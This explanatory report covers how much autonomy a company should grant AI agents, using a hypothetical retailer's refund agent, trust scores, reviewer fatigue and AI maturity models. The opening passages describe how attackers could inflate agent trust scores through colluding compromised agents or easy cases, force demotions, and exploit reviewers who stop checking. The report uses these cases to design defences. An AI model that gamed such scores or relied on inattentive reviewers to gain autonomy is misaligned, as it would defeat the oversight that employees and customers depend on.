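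Attackers can also manipulate trust scores. The score in *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) combines an agent's recent behaviour, its history, its compliance with policies and its reputation among other agents. Letting scores decay stops an old reputation from hiding new misconduct indefinitely. But compromised agents could rate one another highly, and an attacker could raise an agent's score with easy cases before attempting a valuable one. Independent records, such as the payment system's log, are safer evidence than other agents' opinions. The retailer should also weigh evidence by the size and kind of claim, so that handling a thousand £5 refunds doesn't qualify an agent for a £500 limit.

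Attackers could also exploit automatic demotion. If they provoked the agent into breaking policy in just over 1% of its actions, they could make the software restrict it and send thousands of claims to overworked employees. Blocking new claims from the suspicious accounts may be better than demoting the agent for everyone.

Larsen and Moghaddam prevent agents from writing to their own trust settings, but acknowledge that an attacker might poison the material the agents read or bypass the check on changes. Requiring a human to approve any increase in an agent's autonomy helps only if that person examines evidence the attacker could not alter.

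### Reviewers who stop looking

Most rules for raising an agent's autonomy count an accepted action as a correct one, so careless reviewers make an agent look better. The Cloud Security Alliance requires a 95% acceptance rate before an agent can act alone. But Anthropic's paid testers accepted most of the plainly dangerous commands they saw, so a poor agent could meet a requirement based on acceptance.

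A rule that rewards improvement is even more vulnerable to reviewer fatigue. Suppose an agent always gets 4% of refunds wrong, and reviewers tire and go from catching 70% of the errors to catching 20%. The correction rate falls from 2.8% to 0.8%. This counts as an improvement under Weber and Taneja's rule, and if the acceptable rate is 1%, the agent needs only a signature to be promoted. Weber and Taneja recognise this danger and recommend periodically planting errors to check whether reviewers catch them.

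Inattentive auditors can also keep an agent from being demoted. The alarm odds calculated above hold only if employees spot every error in the audit sample. If they spot 70%, they will find an average of seven errors instead of ten after the error rate doubles, and the chance of an alarm drops from 54% to about 17%. If detection halves as the error rate doubles, they will keep finding the usual five errors and see no change. The retailer should plant errors in its audit sample as well as in the approval queue, and set the alarm according to what its auditors find.

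Fixed ceilings don't avoid this problem, since someone has to approve the actions above them. Experience doesn't avoid it either, because a supervisor who has seen hundreds of good refunds may have learned when to look closely or may have stopped looking.

### Combining the approaches

The four approaches conflict only if each one has to decide everything. The retailer can give them different jobs and let the strictest limit apply:

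*payment limit* = min(*ceiling*, *granted limit*, *current limit*)

The ceiling on an agent's autonomy depends on how much harm an error could do. A manager uses the agent's record to grant a limit below that ceiling. Software can lower the current limit but cannot raise it above the granted one. For example, if the ceiling is £500, the manager grants £200 and software temporarily lowers the limit to £50 during a fraud alert, the agent may pay up to £50. It can still ask for help with a £20 claim, and an experienced supervisor can stop it altogether.

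Under this arrangement, a high score cannot raise an agent's autonomy above the ceiling. The formula for security operations centres would therefore need a separate cap on *A* for each risky task. Automatic promotion might still suit low-stakes, reversible work, such as sorting complaints into queues, where mistakes show up quickly and an employee can move a complaint back.

For payments, a human manager should approve each increase in autonomy, but approval adds little if the manager sees only a high score. The request should include how many comparable claims the agent has handled, which model handled them, how many errors the audit found, and what share of planted errors the auditors caught. Without the last figure, the manager can't tell whether a low error count means that the agent is reliable or that the auditors are missing errors.

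## Whether an organisation's AI maturity should limit autonomy

Many companies cannot produce the evidence a manager needs before raising an agent's limit. Some consultancies, security bodies and suppliers therefore argue that a company should reach a certain level of AI maturity before giving agents much autonomy. AI maturity is a rating of how developed an organisation's data, skills, controls and experience with AI are. Others think the task matters more than the company's maturity, so even a company new to AI can delegate work that is easy to check and undo.

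### How maturity models score a company

A maturity model defines a series of levels and the criteria for placing an organisation at one of them. The best-known example, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), comes from software engineering and sets the practices required at each level.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, drew on CMMI for its AI maturity model. *The MITRE AI Maturity Model and Organizational Assessment Tool Guide* (Bloedorn, Kotras and colleagues, 2023) divides maturity into 20 areas, including strategy, culture, testing, security and monitoring. A company rates itself from 1 to 5 in each area by answering one multiple-choice question. At level 1, AI projects are isolated and have no senior champion. At level 3, documented methods apply across the company, and at level 5 the company keeps improving them. The guide includes suggested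 evidence for each answer. Companies choose their own target levels, since level 5 may not suit every company.

These levels describe how a company runs its AI projects, not what an AI system may do unsupervised. An overall score can also hide dangerous weaknesses. If the retailer scored 4 in 17 areas and 1 in testing, security and monitoring, its average would be 3.55, but it would not be ready to let an agent pay customers. Microsoft's *How to use the agentic AI adoption maturity model* advises against a single overall score because companies are usually stronger in some areas than others.

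MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) instead measures how effective a company's AI is. Weill, Woerner and Sebastian (2024), in *Building Enterprise AI Maturity*, describe four stages, from experimenting with AI to embedding it in all decision-making. They placed 721 companies on this scale using survey ratings of how effectively AI improved operations and customers' experience and supported the company's wider business network. Companies scoring below 50% were at stage 1, and only those scoring 100% were at stage 4. A company could therefore reach the top stage without keeping any logs of what its AI did.

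The consultancy McKinsey has a model that is closer to agent governance. Its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) uses four levels to score companies on strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and controls for agents, a dimension added in 2026. The answers come from people responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment, so some respondents are in effect assessing their own work.

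### From a maturity score to permitted autonomy

The argument for putting maturity first is that a mature company has better controls, which make failures rarer and easier to contain. On this view, people then have good reason to trust the company's agents, so it can safely give the agents more autonomy. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) recommends that companies prove their governance and identity controls while AI only assists people, and extend autonomy afterwards. This is sensible up to a point, because a missing log does less harm when an employee still makes every payment.

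Most maturity models leave the last step vague, but the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a security non-profit, turns a score into a decision. Its model, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), rates each agent workflow on two scales. One covers the type of agent, from unapproved tools and suppliers' assistants to agents that execute code or that the company built itself. The other covers governance:

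- **Level 0:** the company has no policies for agents and keeps few logs.
- **Level 1:** it runs pilots without defined limits on autonomy.
- **Level 2:** it has a named owner, keeps logs and requires human involvement in high-impact decisions.
- **Level 3:** it monitors agents continuously, enforces policies in software and can pause an agent with a kill switch.

A colour-coded table shows whether a company's governance is strong enough for the type of agent. If it isn't, the company can add controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are enough. The second option makes the model useful to a company with weak governance, which can still run an agent with very limited permissions.

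However, the type of agent is a poor guide to the harm it could do. A custom agent that can only read orders is much less dangerous than one an employee assembled from ready-made parts and connected to the payment system, so the retailer would still need to score each action.

Other models define maturity partly by autonomy. In an example from Salesforce, which sells agents, an airline's level 1 agent answers questions about cancellations, while its level 2 agent can book a new flight. HFS Research (2026), which surveyed 505 decision-makers at large companies, includes comfort with autonomous decisions in its description of the top level. Under these definitions, mature companies will have agents with more autonomy even if maturity does nothing to make that autonomy safe.

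### What the surveys found

In late 2024, before most of the agents discussed here existed, Gartner (2025) surveyed 432 people in six countries and rated their organisations' AI maturity using seven questions. Business units trusted new AI solutions and were ready to use them in 57% of high-maturity organisations, compared with 14% of low-maturity ones. High-maturity organisations were also more likely to keep AI projects running for at least three years (45% against 20%).

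Gartner reported a large gap in trust but not whether the trust was justified. A business unit that relied on an inaccurate system would count towards the 57%. The published figures also compare only the two ends of the scale, with average scores of 4.2–4.5 and 1.6–2.2, so they do not show what a company gains by moving from level 2 to level 3.

McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026 and found that the average AI maturity score had risen from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year, although only about 30% of organisations reached level 3 in strategy, governance or agent controls. Organisations that had clearly assigned responsibility for AI averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those that had not. That comparison is partly circular because McKinsey's maturity score includes governance.

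Over the same year, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident stayed at roughly 8%. This doesn't support the claim that higher maturity leads to fewer failures, though maturity may still have helped if companies used more AI or became better at noticing incidents. McKinsey also reports declining confidence in how organisations respond to incidents. Almost 60% of respondents from affected organisations described the response as satisfactory or worse, but that is only about 24 respondents, including some who were satisfied.

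In *Grow Enterprise AI Maturity for Bottom-Line Impact* (Woerner, 2025), MIT CISR reports a new survey of 152 companies. The share at stage 3 or 4 was 64%, up from 38% in 2022. The table shows how far each stage's profit was above or below the industry average, in percentage points.

| Survey | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, 721 companies | −9.6 | −2.2 | +8.7 | +10.4 |
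| 2025, 152 companies | −15.1 | −1.4 | +0.8 | +9.9 |

Woerner concludes that companies gain most by moving from stage 2 to stage 3. The 2022 figures fit that conclusion, but in the 2025 figures the profit gap between those stages was only 2.2 points, compared with 13.7 between stages 1 and 2, where the gap in growth was also largest. MIT CISR assigns a company's stage using the improvement AI has made to its operations, and that improvement should itself raise profit. The link between stage and profit is therefore not evidence that agents can safely work unsupervised.

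Surveys of specific practices are more useful. Gartner (2025) found in a later survey of 360 people that organisations that regularly audited and assessed their AI systems were over three times as likely to get high value from generative AI. A company can start auditing without first improving its culture or strategy. But the finding is a correlation, and companies that already get high value from AI have more reason to pay for audits.

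Google Cloud's *The State of AI Security & Governance* (2025) reports that organisations with formal governance were twice as likely to adopt agentic AI. However, an organisation can adopt an agent without giving it much autonomy, and some companies may have written their policies because they were about to buy agents.

### Whether maturity is the cause

None of these surveys followed the same companies over time. Even the MIT CISR figures come from separate samples, so they cannot show that any particular company moved up a stage, let alone that its agents failed less often afterwards.

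Company size could explain much of the link between maturity and trust. Suppose 80 of 100 large companies are mature, but only 20 of 100 small ones are. Staff trust AI at 60% of the large companies and 10% of the small ones, whether or not the companies are mature. Overall, staff would still trust AI at 50% of mature companies and only 20% of the others. Company size could also explain McKinsey's finding that maturity is higher among organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI, because few small companies could spend that much.

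Success may also raise maturity. A company whose refund agent works well will probably expand its budget, train more staff and write better procedures, and so score higher in the next maturity survey. HFS Research notes that its most advanced companies were already ahead in generative AI before they embedded agents widely.

Self-assessment is another problem, because people can rate a written policy as if it were a working control. *The CASE Framework* (2026) notes that maturity models measure whether governance activities exist and how widely a company has adopted them. In the survey for Cequence, most respondents were confident about their agents' access, but only a third enforced least privilege. A maturity questionnaire based on that confidence would give most of these companies a good score.

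An outside assessment is not necessarily consistent either. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used language models as judges to rate software agents rather than companies. On a repeat rating, 27 of 30 agents got the same result when the judges saw the same evidence, but only 11 of 22 did when the researchers changed which evidence the judges saw. A company's self-rating probably depends at least as much on which documents its staff choose to consider. Under *AgentStripes*, an agent can also get no more than two of the seven stripes without evidence from actual runs, a rule that company assessments could usefully copy.

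Maturity models for whole organisations rely on self-assessment, surveys, interviews or simulation. One simulation, cited in *The CASE Framework*, linked higher governance maturity to fewer risk incidents. But a simulation depends on its designers' assumptions about how well controls work, which is what a company needs to find out. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes its own six-level maturity model as unvalidated.

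The organisations that publish AI maturity models often benefit from them. Gartner and McKinsey sell advice on AI, and MIT CISR's funders include consultancies such as PwC and AlixPartners. Accenture developed a model with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and has piloted it with Fortune 500 companies, according to ChannelDrive's *Accenture, Carnegie Mellon University SEI Launch AI Adoption Maturity Model*. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CMU and Accenture Release AI Adoption Maturity Model* notes that Accenture also sells services to implement it. These interests don't make the models wrong, but few of the organisations would gain from finding that a company can skip the assessment.

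Mature companies may also give agents less autonomy because they know more about how agents fail, which could explain the caution of MSD and OCBC. In Gartner's 2024 survey, 48% of leaders at high-maturity organisations named security threats among their top three barriers, while a leading problem for low-maturity organisations was finding a use for AI. If a company learns from experience where its agents are unreliable, higher maturity should sometimes lead to less autonomy.

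### A small shop and a large bank

Company-wide ratings can be especially misleading for small firms. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2026) argues that maturity models designed for large companies equate maturity with scale and sophistication, so they may underrate a small firm that uses AI effectively.

A hypothetical furniture shop has eight employees, no AI strategy and no AI specialist. It wants an agent to sort 200 emails a day into folders such as orders, deliveries and complaints. Sorting them by hand takes 15 seconds each, or 50 minutes a day. If the agent misfiles 5% and an employee needs 30 seconds to move each one to the right folder, corrections take five minutes a day.

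The shop would probably get the lowest score in most of MITRE's areas, but it has no good reason to wait. It does need to give the agent an account that cannot delete or send emails, and to have someone check every folder each day, because a misfiled complaint about a collapsing chair could be urgent. If the agent used the owner's login and could delete messages permanently, the task would no longer be easy to reverse.

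A hypothetical bank has the top score in all 20 areas and wants an agent to release payments for house purchases. These payments average £300,000, and the bank usually cannot recover them once sent. The agent has handled 10,000 payments in shadow mode without an error. By the 3/*n* rule, its true error rate could still be 0.03%, an expected loss of £90 per payment. At that rate, a human check that costs £10 and catches 70% of errors would prevent an expected loss of £63, so the bank should keep the check despite its perfect maturity score.

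Maturity still helps the bank measure how many errors its reviewers catch, find out quickly when something goes wrong and verify the recipient's account in code. Holding each payment for a day so that employees could cancel mistakes might justify more autonomy, but it would not change the maturity score.

These cases favour task-level limits, and companies' behaviour is broadly consistent with such limits. G2, a software marketplace, reports in *Bounded Autonomy* that 72% of its survey respondents said companies build trust in AI by piloting it in low-stakes areas first. In another McKinsey survey, of 1,719 people, 12% reported scaling agents in IT but only 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026). Companies evidently treat different kinds of work differently, though some of that gap must come from companies that do no manufacturing.

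The task and the company can't be considered entirely separately, because whether a task is reversible depends partly on the company doing it. Deleting a customer record is a minor error if the company can restore it in ten minutes, but a serious one if its backups don't work. *Separating Capability from Permission* therefore assesses an agent's permitted autonomy within its full operating environment, including the procedures around it.

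### Which parts of maturity matter

The retailer can therefore ignore its overall score and test the few items that safe delegation depends on. The table includes a suggested test for each.

| Item | Why it matters | Test for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced permissions | They limit the loss from any error or attack | Try to send a refund to a new card |
| Reliable logs | They let employees find errors and count them | Trace one of last week's refunds from the complaint to the bank record |
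| Working rollback | It makes errors in the retailer's own records reversible | Restore yesterday's order database in a test environment |
| Named owner | Someone has the authority and duty to stop the agent | Call the owner on a Saturday night and time how long it takes to block payments |
| Effective checking | It shows how many errors the reviewers miss | Plant 50 wrong claims and count how many they reject |

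When a control fails a test, the organisation should restrict the agent's actions that depend on it. If the order database cannot be restored, the agent should not change records in it but can still look up orders. If nobody can stop payments at the weekend, the agent can pay refunds only on weekdays.

An AI strategy, research partnerships and a culture of innovation affect safety much less directly. They may help the retailer find good uses for agents and pay for controls, but the lack of a strategy document is no reason to stop an agent from sorting emails. Staff training falls in between, because it matters a great deal for the people who review claims and much less for everyone else.

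Company-wide limits do make sense for resources that agents share. Suppose the retailer has four reviewers who can each check 60 proposals carefully in a day, or 240 in total, and ten agents that each send 40 proposals a day for approval. Each agent looks well supervised on its own, but together they send 400 proposals, so the reviewers will either fall behind or stop reading them properly. An owner responsible for 30 agents can be overloaded in the same way, as can a security team investigating several incidents at once. Scoring each task separately would miss this problem, so the retailer should check whether these people have time for another agent before adding one.
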